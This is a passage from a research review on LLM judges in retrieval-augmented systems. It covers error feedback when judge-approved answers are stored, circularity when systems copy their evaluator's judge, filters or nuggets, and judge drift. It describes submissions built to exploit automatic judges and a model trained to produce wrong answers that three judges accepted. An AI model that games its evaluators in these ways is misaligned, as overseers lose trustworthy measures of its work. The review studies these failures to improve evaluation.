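3. A third customer asks whether the refund for an opened blender is complete. The retriever returns both saved answers, and the system promises a full refund. The two entries seem to confirm each other, although both come from the same mistake.

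The judge was wrong in the first round, and by the second it could no longer catch the claim. It applied the groundedness test correctly in that round, and even a perfect judge would have passed the reply given the same passages. Better retrieval wouldn't help either. *ConsistencyGate* (2026) points out that even a perfect retriever will return a false fact once it is in the store.

### Does a second approval add anything?

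Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) describe a general form of this problem in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*. In semantic laundering, a system treats a weakly justified claim as well justified because the claim has passed through a trusted interface, such as a tool call. Romanchuk and Bondar argue that a step strengthens a claim's justification only if it adds a new observation or a newly validated rule of inference. A database query or a sensor can supply observations, and sorting or filtering preserves them, but a language model only generates more statements. Common agent frameworks record the outputs of all of these as observations.

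Romanchuk and Bondar's central theorem assumes that the system treats statements from the agent and from its tools as interchangeable, accepts every tool result as an observation, and can let statements from language models influence which claims it asserts. One model's statement can then certify another's, so circular justification is unavoidable. They conclude that a stronger judge can't solve this, since even an ideal language model produces statements rather than observations.

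The paper derives this from its definitions and presents it as an architectural result, not an empirical one. It seems too strong for a judge's first verdict. If 80% of answers are correct, and a judge passes 90% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones, then about 92% of the answers it passes are correct. The first verdict is therefore useful evidence, even though a language model produced it. But if the system later retrieves the saved answer as support for the same claim, the judge will pass the claim whether or not it is true. The second approval adds no information, so the chance that the claim is true stays at about 92%.

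Romanchuk and Bondar propose basing trust on the kind of source a claim comes from, not the channel that delivers it. Each entry in a retrieval store would then need its own source label, because a database query can return text that a language model wrote.

### Checking an outside source

Under Romanchuk and Bondar's definition, a judge that consults an independent document adds an observation. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) measured how much difference this makes. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered factual questions, graded its own answers without seeing the correct ones, and stored the answers and grades. It approved 31% of its wrong answers. In the same role, GPT-5.4 approved 41% of its wrong answers.

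The researchers then had other verifiers check 300 of Haiku's stored answers and lowered the grades of those that looked wrong. Before this correction, the stored grades had a correlation of 0.22 with the truth.

| Verifier | Correlation of its verdicts with the truth | Correlation of stored grades with the truth afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Average of three GPT-5.4 models | 0.20 | 0.27 |
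| Verifier with retrieved evidence | 0.76 | 0.81 |

GPT-5.4 tended to overrate the same answers as Haiku, even though the two models come from different companies. The correlation between their errors was 0.31, compared with only 0.05 between Haiku's errors and those of the verifier with retrieved evidence. On these questions, an outside source helped, and Romanchuk and Bondar were largely right that a stronger judge wouldn't.

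Short factual questions suit this kind of check because their answers are easy to look up. The source used for checking also has to be independent of the store. If the verifier's search returns the saved answer about opened items, the check is no better than the judge's verdict in the second round.

### An agent that stores what a judge accepts

There is little direct evidence on RAG stores where a judge decides which answers are added. The closest controlled experiment, in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025), used agents that store worked examples to imitate, not facts to cite.

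They tested three agents, all running on GPT-4o-mini. One writes code to answer questions about patient records (2,392 tasks), one plans a car's path over the next few seconds (2,000 tasks), and one identifies attacks on networked devices (1,200 tasks). Each agent started with 100 to 180 examples and retrieved the most similar ones for every new task. Xiong and colleagues compared four rules for what to store:

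- nothing new
- every result
- results that an LLM accepts
- results that match the known answer closely enough, as a stand-in for human review

For driving, the LLM judge saw the car's state, its surroundings, the goal and the planned path, and answered yes or no. For network attacks, it saw the traffic data and the agent's answer. The patient-records agent had no separate judge, and the LLM rule stored any run that the agent itself declared finished. These are the success rates over all tasks:

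| What the agent stored | Patient records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Everything | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| What an LLM accepted | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| What matched the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

The danger is clearest in the driving task. The LLM's store and the strictly checked one ended at almost the same size (1,161 and 1,178 records), but the agent using the LLM's store had a success rate 14 points lower. It even did worse than the agent that stored nothing new. The published store sizes and success rates imply that at least 240 of the 981 paths the LLM accepted were failures.

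By the same calculation, at least 58% of the accepted results on patient records were wrong, yet the success rate nearly doubled compared with storing nothing. This gain may not carry over to RAG, because a finished program may be a useful template even if its answer is wrong, while a false fact in a RAG store has no such use. On network attacks, the first three rules gave results too close to tell apart.

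Xiong and colleagues traced the harm to imitation. The more a new task resembled a stored one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output. They also ran the driving test with the agent's own paths in memory replaced by correct ones. The agents that stored everything or relied on the LLM fell further behind this version over time, while the one with strict checks caught up.

The effect of deleting records also depended on the evaluator. One rule removed records that the agent had retrieved several times with poor results. Success on network attacks rose from 63.3% to 67.7% when results were judged against the known answers, but fell from 60.7% to 53.1% when the LLM judged them. Removing rarely retrieved records, which requires no judge, shrank the LLM-gated stores by 63% to 85% and lowered success by about one percentage point.

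### How far the errors build up

Asadolahi and colleagues modelled the build-up of errors in an agent that writes database queries. The agent grades its own queries and sees those grades when it retrieves similar past work. Let p be the share of trusted entries that are wrong. The agent's error rate is e = e₀ + κp, where e₀ is its error rate with a clean store and κ is the effect of wrong entries. If the grader accepts a share ℓ of wrong queries and s of correct ones, the wrong share among newly trusted entries is

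p′ = eℓ / (eℓ + (1 − e)s)

The researchers estimated e₀ at 0.32, κ at 0.38, ℓ at 0.76 and s at 0.90. Applying the formula repeatedly from a clean store gives 28%, then 39%, then 43%, approaching a limit of 45%. With a stricter grader that accepted only 31% of wrong queries, the limit would be about 18%.

The actual share was 42%. This match is weak evidence of feedback, because the wrong share follows arithmetically from the agent's overall error rate and the grader's two acceptance rates. The stronger evidence is κ, because at every level of difficulty the agent made more errors when more of the trusted entries it retrieved were wrong.

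Even so, the self-graded memory helped slightly. On the 1,534 questions of the BIRD benchmark, accuracy was 52.4% without memory and 54.0% with it. It rose to 56.9%, averaged over two runs, when a program lowered the grades of entries whose queries failed to run, returned nothing, or searched for a name that wasn't in the question. About 90% of those entries were wrong.

The program missed many errors, but its flags were precise enough that it could still help. If g is the gain from demoting a wrong entry and h the loss from demoting a sound one, demotion does more good than harm when the share of flagged entries that are wrong exceeds h/(g + h). For research agents, Asadolahi and colleagues suggest checking whether citations lead to supporting documents and whether sources agree. Agreement would be misleading in the blender example, because two of the sources are copies of one mistake.

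### Generated text in a search corpus

Earlier work studied similar feedback on the public web, where no judge decides what gets in. Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spiral of Silence*, began with human-written text and 200 questions from each of four datasets. Five language models wrote a short background document for every question without retrieval, and all of these documents went into the index. In each later round, the models used the top five search results to write new documents, which also went into the index. The simulation ran for ten rounds.

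Retrieval improved at first. With keyword search, the share of TriviaQA questions with a correct answer in the top five results rose from 62.5% to 82.0%. Over the following rounds, this measure fell for most search methods, by an average of 21.4% on one dataset and 19.4% on another. The accuracy of the models' answers barely changed.

By the tenth round, the top results almost always contained the correct answer for questions that the models got right, and almost never for those they got wrong. The documents that could have corrected an error had dropped out of the top results, which a team tracking only answer accuracy would not have noticed.

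Human-written text also fell below 10% of the top 50 results. This was largely due to the experiment's design, since by the end the index held 50 generated documents for each question, enough to fill all 50 places. *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (Yu, Kim and Kim, 2026) used a smaller share of generated text. When generated text made up 67% of the available pages, it made up more than 80% of the retrieved results, and answer accuracy again remained stable.

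### Retrievers that favour generated text

Some retrievers rank generated text above human text with the same meaning, so volume isn't the only possible cause. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (Xion and Nejdl, 2026) found that this preference depends on training. The study put human-written passages and a language model's rewrites of them in one index. On scientific claims, the retriever Contriever initially ranked a relevant human version first for 27.7% of queries and a generated one for 22.7%. After training on MS MARCO's relevance labels, the figures were 24.0% and 31.0%.

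In *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested 13 retrievers on 14 datasets. The five trained mainly on relevance labels favoured generated text on every dataset, though not always by a significant margin. The other eight gave mixed results.

Huang and colleagues suggest that these retrievers learn a shortcut. Passages that people label as relevant and generated text both tend to be more predictable to a language model than other passages. Wang and colleagues had already proposed in 2025 that retrievers favour predictable text. But predictability is probably only a small part of the explanation, because its correlation with the retrievers' scores was at most 0.033 in absolute value, and Xion and Nejdl found that a similar measure matched relevance little better than chance. Huang and colleagues reduced the preference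 by balancing the style of the training examples, or by removing the corresponding component from the retriever's vectors.

A saved answer has another advantage over an original document because the system wrote it to answer a question much like the next user's.

### Filters, labels and separate indexes

Chen and colleagues tried two filters on the search results, but neither stopped the decline in human-written text. The first removed text that a detector classed as generated. It kept human-written text above 30% of the top five results on one dataset but lowered answer accuracy on every dataset, probably because the detector also removed useful human text. The second filter, which removed near-duplicates, maintained or improved accuracy but preserved less human text.

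Stricter admission checks screen claims before they reach the store. *ConsistencyGate* prompts a model several times to score how well the source text supports a new fact, and stores the fact only if the average score passes a threshold. Averaging wouldn't correct a model that consistently accepts half-supported sentences, and the check loses its value if the source text already includes saved answers.

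Labels seem to be weak protection if the labelled text stays in the prompt. In one test from *What to Admit and How to Present* (2026), the prompt included notes on how far each memory should influence the model, and instructions to acknowledge the memories without adopting them. The model still failed in 42.5% of 200 cases. Removing all memories eliminated the misleading influence in another test, but accuracy on personalised tasks fell to 1%. Those memories were about users, and the notes didn't give the origin of a claim, so provenance labels in a RAG prompt might work better or worse.

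A label can also control which passages the system retrieves. *Training the Knowledge Base through Evidence Distillation and Write-Back Enrichment* (2026) describes a system that keeps its new entries in a separate index, so developers can replace them or roll them back without changing the original documents. The system still merges results from both indexes before it answers, so the separation alone wouldn't stop a false entry from supporting a new answer.

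With separate indexes, however, a team could let the system search both but give the judge only the original documents. In the second round of the blender example, the judge would compare the reply with the returns policy, which doesn't mention opened items, and would have another chance to reject the claim. None of these studies tested that arrangement.

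## Building RAG systems from the parts of their evaluator

Researchers routinely publish their evaluation methods, so a developer can build the same relevance judge, citation check or style of nugget into a new RAG system. This often improves the system. But if the published evaluator then grades it, a high score may show only that the system and the evaluator make the same choices. This problem is known as *circularity*.

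### A relevance judge that also works as a ranker

The relevance judge UMBRELA is an open-source copy of a method that Microsoft developed for Bing. In *UMBRELA*, Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o read a query and one passage and return a grade from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (devoted to the query, with the exact answer). They compared its grades with those of TREC assessors on five years of earlier search tasks. Agreement on the four grades was low (kappa of 0.31 to 0.37), but the two sets of grades ranked search systems similarly (tau of 0.87 to 0.94). Some of the disagreement looks like human error. For a query about the daily life of Thai people, an assessor gave the top grade to a passage about the Thai flag, while UMBRELA gave the passage 0.

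The TREC 2024 RAG track tested UMBRELA on new queries. Participants ranked 100 passages for each of 301 queries, and human assessors graded results for 27 of those queries without a model's help. Tau between the ranking of submissions based on the assessors' grades and the ranking based on UMBRELA's was 0.89. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues, 2024) concluded that UMBRELA's judgements "can replace fully manual judgments" when the aim is to measure whole submissions.

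Clarke and Dietz (2024) reject that conclusion in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*. They argue that grading passages for relevance and ranking them are the same task, so a participant can sort its results by UMBRELA's grades before submitting them.

The usual measure for rankings is normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG). In its simplest form, it adds up each passage's grade divided by log₂(position + 1), then divides the total by the highest total any order could achieve. For example, suppose UMBRELA grades passages A, B and C as 3, 2 and 0, while people grade them 1, 3 and 0.

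| Order returned | NDCG by UMBRELA's grades | NDCG by people's grades |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C (sorted by UMBRELA) | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| B, A, C | 0.91 | 1.00 |

UMBRELA gives the first system a perfect score even though people would prefer the second. The first system may still have improved, for example if its previous order was C, A, B.

### Better rankings, less reliable scores

Clarke and Dietz simulated what would have happened if every participant in the 2024 track had used UMBRELA this way. They reordered all the submissions by UMBRELA's grades and scored the results twice, once with those grades and once with the assessors'.

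By the assessors' grades, reordering consistently improved the submissions. But UMBRELA became a worse guide to which of them was best:

| Submissions compared | Tau before reordering | Tau after reordering |
|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.84–0.85 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Top 10 | not given | 0.38 |
| Top 5 | not given | −0.40 |

*Insider Knowledge*, the 2026 study of Crucible, compares the 0.63 with the original 0.89, which makes the fall look larger than it was. The 0.89 covers all 75 submissions, including 15 weak ones that any judge could place near the bottom. Among the top 60, tau fell from about 0.85 to 0.63. Among the top 20, it fell by only 0.07, because UMBRELA was already poor at ordering the best submissions.

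The results for the top five and ten are even less certain. A tau of −0.40 among five systems means that UMBRELA ranked three of the ten pairs in the same order as the assessors. The assessors' order is also uncertain, since it is based on 27 queries and Clarke and Dietz report no error bars.

The score inflation is clearer. After reordering, twelve systems scored above 0.95 by UMBRELA's grades but only 0.68 to 0.72 by the assessors'. Every system had ordered its passages by UMBRELA's grades, so their scores could differ only because of which 100 passages each had retrieved.

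Clarke's team had also entered two real submissions built on LLM relevance judgements. One reordered the track's baseline ranking by an LLM's grades, which moved it from 9th to 4th place under human assessment and from 7th to 3rd under UMBRELA. The team designed the other to exploit the automatic evaluation. GPT-4o graded passages pooled from 15 preliminary rankings, then compared the best of them in pairs. This submission ranked 5th under UMBRELA but 28th under human assessment. The team hadn't used UMBRELA's instructions for it, so keeping those instructions secret would not have prevented the gap.

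### LLM rankers under LLM judges

A system can benefit from sharing an evaluator's preferences even if nobody copied the evaluator. Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, compared seven LLM rankers with artificial rankings built from human relevance grades. One of these sorted the passages perfectly by those grades, and the others contained deliberate mistakes. Every ranker worked on the same 100 passages per query, found by BM25, a long-established keyword method. These are some of the NDCG scores for the 43 queries from TREC 2019:

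| Ranking | Human grades | Gemini 1.5 Pro's grades |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.506 | 0.712 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash as ranker | 0.747 | 0.947 |
| Sorted by human grades, then first and last swapped | 0.803 | 0.836 |
| Sorted by human grades | 0.892 | 0.864 |

Gemini 1.5 Pro scored all seven LLM rankers above the perfect human ordering, both here and on 54 queries from 2020. Six of the seven used T5 models rather than Gemini, so the effect isn't limited to a judge scoring rankers built on closely related models.

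Balog and colleagues call this a bias towards LLM rankers. That is probably right, but their test is also circular. No ranking of those 100 passages could beat one sorted by human grades when the same grades provide the score. If an LLM ranker had moved the Thai flag passage to the bottom, that would have counted as a mistake under the assessors' grades. The experiment shows that LLM rankers and LLM judges share some preferences that the assessors don't have, and some of those preferences may be correct.

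The artificial rankings also tested the judge with no LLM ranker involved. All six differed significantly from one another by human grades. Gemini 1.5 Pro put 12 of the 15 pairs in the right order for 2019 and 14 for 2020. When BM25 and the LLM rankers were added, it got only 49 of 91 pairs right for 2019 and 52 for 2020, barely better than guessing. The judge's apparent accuracy therefore depended heavily on which systems it compared.

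Balog and colleagues found no sign that the judge preferred generated prose. They had Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrite the passages in 4,000 query–passage pairs, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's grades did not rise. The rankers and the judge seem to rate the same passages as relevant, a similarity that a test for self-preference in writing style would miss.

### How Crucible borrows from Auto-ARGUE

Crucible, whose developers modelled it on ARGUE, applies the same idea to whole reports:

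1. Crucible retrieves documents, and Llama 3.3 70B summarises each one and writes question-and-answer nuggets from the summary.
2. The system merges nuggets that ask the same thing, ranks the rest and keeps the top twenty.
3. For each nugget, it looks for passages that answer the question and condenses each one into a single sentence.
4. It selects the sentences it extracted with most confidence, attaches the source document of each as a citation, and joins them into a report.

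An optional filter checks the sentences before the fourth step. It uses the same instructions as Auto-ARGUE to decide whether a citation supports a sentence and whether a sentence covers a nugget. The check uses nuggets that Crucible generated itself.

Auto-ARGUE then grades the finished reports, also with Llama 3.3 70B. Dietz and colleagues used 19 report requests from TREC's 2024 NeuCLIR track, whose collection has ten million documents in Chinese, Russian and Farsi. Assessors had read relevant documents in the original languages and written 10 to 20 nuggets per request on average, without help from an LLM. If an LLM had drafted the nuggets, a similar model could easily have reproduced them, and the experiment would have shown little about how independent human nuggets are.

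One request is about lawsuits over Roundup, Bayer's weedkiller. Crucible generated a question about how many cases Bayer had lost, found a passage and wrote that the company had lost three in which the plaintiffs alleged that Roundup contained a carcinogenic ingredient. That sentence also answers an assessor's question about what the lawsuits allege. Another of Crucible's questions, about how much a court had ordered Bayer to pay Dewayne Johnson, matched one of the assessors' questions.

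### Three kinds of inside knowledge

Dietz and colleagues separated three advantages that a developer might have: knowing what the framework measures, having the evaluator's instructions, and having its nuggets.

For the first, they compared Crucible with two systems that nobody had designed for ARGUE. GINGER also works from nuggets, but its developers built it for a different TREC evaluation, and GPTResearcher is a general research tool. The comparison also included BulletPoints, one of the best entries in the 2024 NeuCLIR track, where assessors had graded reports using ARGUE. *Insider Knowledge* reports that Crucible outperformed GINGER by between 16% and 100%, depending on the measure. A bug had removed the general instructions from some of Crucible's prompts in those runs. Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Incorporating Q&A Nuggets into Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, published results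 with the extraction prompt corrected:

| System | Nuggets covered | Citation support |
|---|---|---|
| GPTResearcher | 0.177 | 0.571 |
| GINGER, with GPT-4o | 0.230 | 0.450 |
| BulletPoints | 0.508 | 0.835 |
| Crucible, no filter | 0.584 | 0.595 |
| Crucible, with filter | 0.562 | 0.932 |

The two papers share most of their authors but explain Crucible's lead differently. *Insider Knowledge* attributes it to knowing the evaluation, while the system paper credits the design, which plans each sentence around a question and keeps its source attached. The comparison can't show which explanation is right, because Crucible and GINGER differ in both their design and their knowledge of the evaluation. GINGER's released version also doesn't produce citations, so the researchers had to assign them afterwards.

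The second advantage is easier to isolate because Crucible can run with or without the filter. In the corrected results, the filter raised citation support from 0.595 to 0.932 and lowered nugget coverage slightly. With three other ways of choosing the source documents, citation support rose from 0.64–0.67 to 0.83–0.96. The filter also raised the number of assessor nuggets per sentence from 0.392 to 0.495. This gain is less circular than the gain in citation support, because the filter had no access to the assessors' nuggets.

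To simulate the third advantage, the researchers gave Crucible the assessors' nuggets instead of its own. Coverage rose by 44% to 59%. When they also used the filter, Crucible scored between 0.97 and 0.99 on nugget coverage, nugget density, relevant sentences and citation support. Dietz and colleagues say they don't consider these scores real achievements.

It is also an extreme case, since no system would guess every nugget. At TREC 2025, short Crucible reports covered between 27% and 35% of the assessors' nuggets in one track, where the median was 33%. The lowest figure came from ranking Crucible's nuggets by how many documents they appeared in. The others came from using a classifier, trained on data from the 2024 track, to recognise nuggets like those people write. Developers can therefore get better at guessing an assessor's nuggets, but Crucible was still far from mastering it.

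There is very little human evidence on whether the high-scoring reports were better. The research team read two reports on one request, one from basic Crucible and one from a version that used both the filter and the assessors' nuggets. Team members disagreed about which report had more relevant facts. One member found the citations in the filtered report more faithful.

### Why a filter can improve reports and spoil the score

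A filter that copies the evaluator can improve reports while making their scores meaningless. Suppose 60% of the sentences a system drafts have a supporting citation. The judge passes 90% of the supported sentences and 30% of the unsupported ones, so it scores the drafts at 0.54 + 0.12 = 0.66. The system then deletes every sentence that the judge fails. Of the remaining sentences, 0.54/0.66, or 82%, have supporting citations, up from 60%. But the same judge passes all of them, so the score rises to 1.00.

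Suppose a second system's drafts are 80% supported. The judge scores them at 0.78, and after the same filter, 92% of the remaining sentences have good citations. Before filtering, the judge correctly scored the second system higher. After filtering, it scores both at 1.00, although the first system's share of bad citations is more than twice the second's.

TREC 2025 produced a pattern much like this. Crucible's developers entered several versions in two tracks. In RAGTIME, a multilingual report-writing track, Auto-ARGUE checked the citations with the same instructions as Crucible's filter. In the RAG track, people checked them. Dietz, Li and colleagues, in *HLTCOE Evaluation Team at TREC 2025*, give these scores:

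| Version of Crucible | RAGTIME, scored by Auto-ARGUE | RAG track, scored by people |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.778 | not judged |
| Citation filter | 0.922 | 0.585 |
| Citation and nugget filters | 0.912 | 0.686 |
| Both filters, sentences written from the question alone | 0.921 | 0.798 |
| Median of all entries | 0.772 | 0.618 |

*Insider Knowledge* gives higher figures for RAGTIME, with citation support rising from 0.83 to 0.99 and the filtered versions all scoring between 0.97 and 0.99. In both sets of figures, Auto-ARGUE gave almost the same scores to versions that people scored anywhere from 0.59 to 0.80.

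The last version in the table did best with the human assessors because Crucible gives the model only a nugget's question, not its expected answer, when the model searches a passage. The other versions provide both, which the developers suspect encourages the model to write the expected answer even if the passage doesn't support it. Withholding the answer produced more faithful citations but covered fewer nuggets. A team that relied on Auto-ARGUE's citation scores would have had no reason to accept the lower coverage.

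The contrast is only suggestive. The tracks had different requests and documents, and the human score gives half credit for partial support, so a 0.92 in one isn't directly comparable with a 0.69 in the other. It is also unclear how much the filter actually helped, because there are no human scores for an unfiltered version. Having people grade the RAGTIME reports would answer both questions.

### Genuine gains from judge components

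Judges can still be useful inside RAG systems. Reordering the 2024 submissions by UMBRELA's grades improved them according to human assessors, who had no part in the reordering. Crucible's developers inspected its filtered reports and concluded that most of the original citations had not been wrong. They thought the filter tended to keep sentences whose source stated the point clearly, which would help readers check it. They also acknowledge that circularity may explain the near-perfect scores.

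Human grades for Crucible's broader design are mixed. In DRAGUN, a TREC 2025 track on helping readers judge whether a news article is trustworthy, Crucible's reports scored 0.157 to 0.173 for covering the assessors' points, compared with a median of 0.108. They also contradicted those points more often than the median entry. In the RAG track, Crucible's nugget coverage was between 0.48 and 0.54, below the median of 0.62. Other teams' entries differ from Crucible in many ways, so these comparisons don't measure the value of planning around nuggets.

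### Judges and systems that adapt to each other

*LLM-Judge-as-a-System* (Dietz) describes what could happen if the whole field adopts such components. Researchers first show that a judge agrees with people on current systems. Developers then find that building the judge into their systems improves them. The next generation of systems shares the judge's preferences, so the original validation no longer applies to them. Developers who trust the judge's scores may then choose worse systems, and they can't detect this from the scores.

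The University of New Hampshire's *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* compares this to defining the relevant documents as BM25's top 20 results. BM25 would then score perfectly, but that wouldn't make it a perfect search method.

Dietz proposes four conditions for trusting a judge as an evaluator:

- The judge and the system don't share a model family, prompts or training signals.
- The judge answers narrow questions that people can inspect, rather than giving one overall score.
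- The grading depends on material, such as human nuggets, that an LLM couldn't guess from the request.
- People check the judge again in every round of evaluation, using current systems.

Auto-ARGUE's grading of filtered Crucible reports met the second condition and broke the first, since the filter used both its model and its instructions.

This is a position paper without new experiments. The first two steps of the account have good support, because researchers validated UMBRELA on existing systems and its grades improved rankings. Adoption also continues, and *DM-Lab at TREC 2026 RAG* (2026) describes an entry that includes ensemble judging. Evidence for the later steps comes from a simulation that reordered every system at once and from one submission designed to exploit the judge. Adoption in practice is gradual and uneven, so the damage could be smaller.

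Dietz is also pessimistic about technical safeguards, because a developer can build an ensemble of judges or varied prompts into a system just as easily as an evaluator can use them. Zhou's arithmetic experiment supports her on ensembles, since training against three judges at once still taught the model to produce wrong answers that all three accepted.

Old human judgements can also become part of a system, which qualifies Dietz's claim that human judgement can't become a reusable component in the same way. Developers have long trained rankers on human relevance labels, and the classifier that chose Crucible's nuggets learned from nuggets that people had written. But a system can't contain judgements that people haven't made yet, which is a good reason for Dietz to insist on fresh ones in every round.

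### Secret nuggets and blinded evaluation

In a blinded evaluation, developers submit finished reports or a working program, and the organisers grade them using secret instructions and nuggets. This prevents a developer from copying the evaluator's filter or planning a report around its questions, but developers can still make good guesses, as Crucible's question about Dewayne Johnson shows. The secrecy also makes the evaluation harder for outsiders to check.

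Keeping evaluation materials secret makes a collection harder to reuse. *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems that Help Readers* (2026) describes a release of DRAGUN's human-written rubrics and an LLM judge, so that later systems' scores can be compared with the original ones. This saves later researchers a great deal of human grading. But developers who have the rubrics can use them to build their systems, as Crucible could with the assessors' nuggets, and that will make high scores on the collection harder to interpret.

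*DoGMaTiQ* generates nuggets for grading reports, and Crucible's developers have also used it to generate the nuggets their system writes from. If an evaluator used it to create a secret nugget bank and a developer ran it on the same request, they could end up with similar questions without exchanging any information.

Organisers can also spend their limited human effort on the best entries, where LLM judges are least reliable. *SIGIR 2025* (2025), the report on the LiveRAG competition, describes two stages of grading. A strong LLM, different from the one the participants used, first scored every entry for correctness and faithfulness. Independent annotators then assessed more than half of the leading entries. Using a different model doesn't remove preferences that LLMs share, but the annotators had a chance to catch entries that had ranked highly because of those preferences.

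TREC Auto-Judge applies blinding to the judges. Its pilot gave participants anonymised entries from four TREC 2025 tracks: RAG, RAGTIME, DRAGUN and BioGen, which covers biomedical questions. Participants built judges to grade those entries and could submit either the results or the program, which runs on the TIRA platform. The organisers planned to compare each judge's ranking with the track's official one, mainly using Kendall's tau. Dietz and colleagues also distributed their altered versions of Crucible through the track, so that developers can test whether their judges overrate reports that have passed through an evaluator's filter.

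A single tau across all entries could still hide the failures that Clarke and Dietz found among the best systems. The official ranking also has to be independent of the judges being tested. RAGTIME's first citation scores came from Auto-ARGUE, so a judge that reproduced them would have matched another LLM's ratings and repeated its failure to distinguish the filtered versions of Crucible.

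## Recalibrating the judge while the system runs

TREC can recheck its judges against people whenever a new set of entries arrives, but a company's RAG system answers questions every day, and its judge can become less accurate between checks. *PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) calls this *judge drift*, in which an unchanged judge comes to agree less with the people whose standards it should apply because the cases it grades have changed.

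### Judge drift and changes to the judge

Suppose a judge agrees with people on 95% of answers to simple questions but only 70% of answers that compare several documents. If a tenth of the questions need comparisons, overall agreement is 92.5%. If that share rises to half, agreement falls to 82.5%, even though the judge's model and prompt haven't changed.

New documents can have the same effect. A new policy changes the standard for judging answers. If the company decides that every answer about refunds must name the country it applies to, a judge without that rule will keep passing answers that staff now reject. The team's saved human labels will also be out of date. In a closed loop, the optimiser is another cause, because each round produces answers unlike the ones people used to check the judge.

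A change in the judge model is a separate problem, which Yang and colleagues examine in their audit. A team can detect it by keeping some old answers with their original scores and having the judge grade them again. If the scores shift by more than the judge's usual noise, the model or its settings have changed. Unchanged scores don't rule out judge drift, which a team can detect only by having people label recent answers.

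According to Google's *Agent and Model Evaluations in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform are now GA*, if a team scores test cases and live traffic consistently, drift in production points to a problem with the agent rather than the measurement. This is true only if the judge is as accurate on the live cases as it was on the test cases.

Updating a judge for a new policy can also make it apply its existing rules less reliably. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to be Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, describe an answer that encouraged a parent to give a 10-year-old melatonin for sleep. Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that the answer broke a rule on regulated advice when given only that rule, but found no violation when given the whole OpenAI Model Spec, which contains the rule. All the judges they tested became less consistent as the set of rules grew, almost always by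 becoming more lenient. Clearer rules and further training of the judge helped, but prompts for structured reasoning did not help reliably. Teams should therefore retest a judge on its existing rules whenever they add a new one.

### How PromptOps updates the prompt

PromptOps stores each of the judge's scores alongside human feedback on the same case, and uses these records to rewrite the judge's prompt. Kleinkop and colleagues tested it on conversations from German and English online shopping, without retrieval. The judges were GPT-5.4 nano and Gemma 4 26B. In each run, the judge scored 500 conversation turns in order, on a scale of 1 to 5. The error was the average difference between its scores and the human ratings.

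One way to trigger an update was a fixed schedule with growing gaps, after turns 20, 50, 95, 163, 265 and 417. The other was to update when the error over the latest 20 or 50 labelled turns reached a threshold of 0.4 or 0.6. The count then restarted, so the next update needed another 20 or 50 labelled turns.

The new prompt came from one or more of these methods:

- *Rubric Synthesis* has GPT-5.4 read some recent cases and write twelve scoring guides, six from scratch and six by revising the current one. It tests all of them against the current guide and keeps the best.
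- *GEPA* has a language model study records of the judge's work and revise the prompt. It keeps several candidates that do well on different cases.
- *SIMBA* adds either a rule or a worked example at each step.
- *Example selection* leaves the instructions alone and searches for the most useful set of labelled examples to include.

### Recovery after a sudden change

To induce drift, Kleinkop and colleagues abruptly changed the mix of human scores after turn 214. This changed the cases but not the standard for judging them. The table covers Low–First, one of three types of stream. It shows the median reduction in the judge's error across three runs, compared with the original prompt. A negative figure means updating made the judge worse.

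| Judge and method | Before the change | Just after | After the next update | After the last update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, Rubric Synthesis (small) | 54% | −8% | −4% | 32% |
| GPT, Rubric Synthesis (medium) | 58% | −12% | 11% | 25% |
| GPT, example selection | 11% | 5% | 9% | 11% |
| GPT, GEPA | 53% | 1% | 17% | 16% |
| GPT, GEPA then example selection | 51% | 21% | 26% | 27% |
| GPT, SIMBA then Rubric Synthesis | 58% | 7% | 5% | 34% |
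| Gemma, Rubric Synthesis (small) | 52% | 1% | 34% | 36% |
| Gemma, Rubric Synthesis (large) | 59% | −11% | 16% | 39% |
| Gemma, example selection | 40% | 40% | 34% | 32% |
| Gemma, SIMBA (small) | 57% | 43% | 37% | 43% |
| Gemma, SIMBA (medium) | 59% | 31% | 46% | 51% |
| Gemma, SIMBA then Rubric Synthesis | 51% | 23% | 37% | 39% |

Every method ended ahead of the original prompt, but most regained only part of their earlier advantage. Rewritten scoring guides were especially fragile. On another type of stream, Split, the medium version of Rubric Synthesis made GPT's error 78% larger than the original prompt's just after the change, and the next update raised that to 106%. The judge recovered after the last update, but over the whole stream it did 6% worse than it would have with no updates.

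One likely cause is how PromptOps chose its test cases. By default, it tested new prompts on the cases it had learned from in the previous update. At turn 265, those cases came from turns 96 to 163, before the change, so it chose the prompt that best graded the old kind of case. Kleinkop and colleagues also suspect that the prompts had become too specific to old feedback, though their experiment doesn't establish the cause. Reserving some of the newest labels for testing would be an obvious precaution.

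The published figures also suggest that much of this loss was not judge drift in the strict sense. The figures imply that the error of GPT's original prompt fell at the change on the Low–First and Split streams, from just over 0.8 to a little over 0.6. The original prompt therefore came closer to human judgements, even as the updated prompts moved further from them. On the third type of stream, the original prompt's error rose from just under 0.5 to about 0.75, which fits the definition of judge drift, and all six updating methods increased their lead over it.

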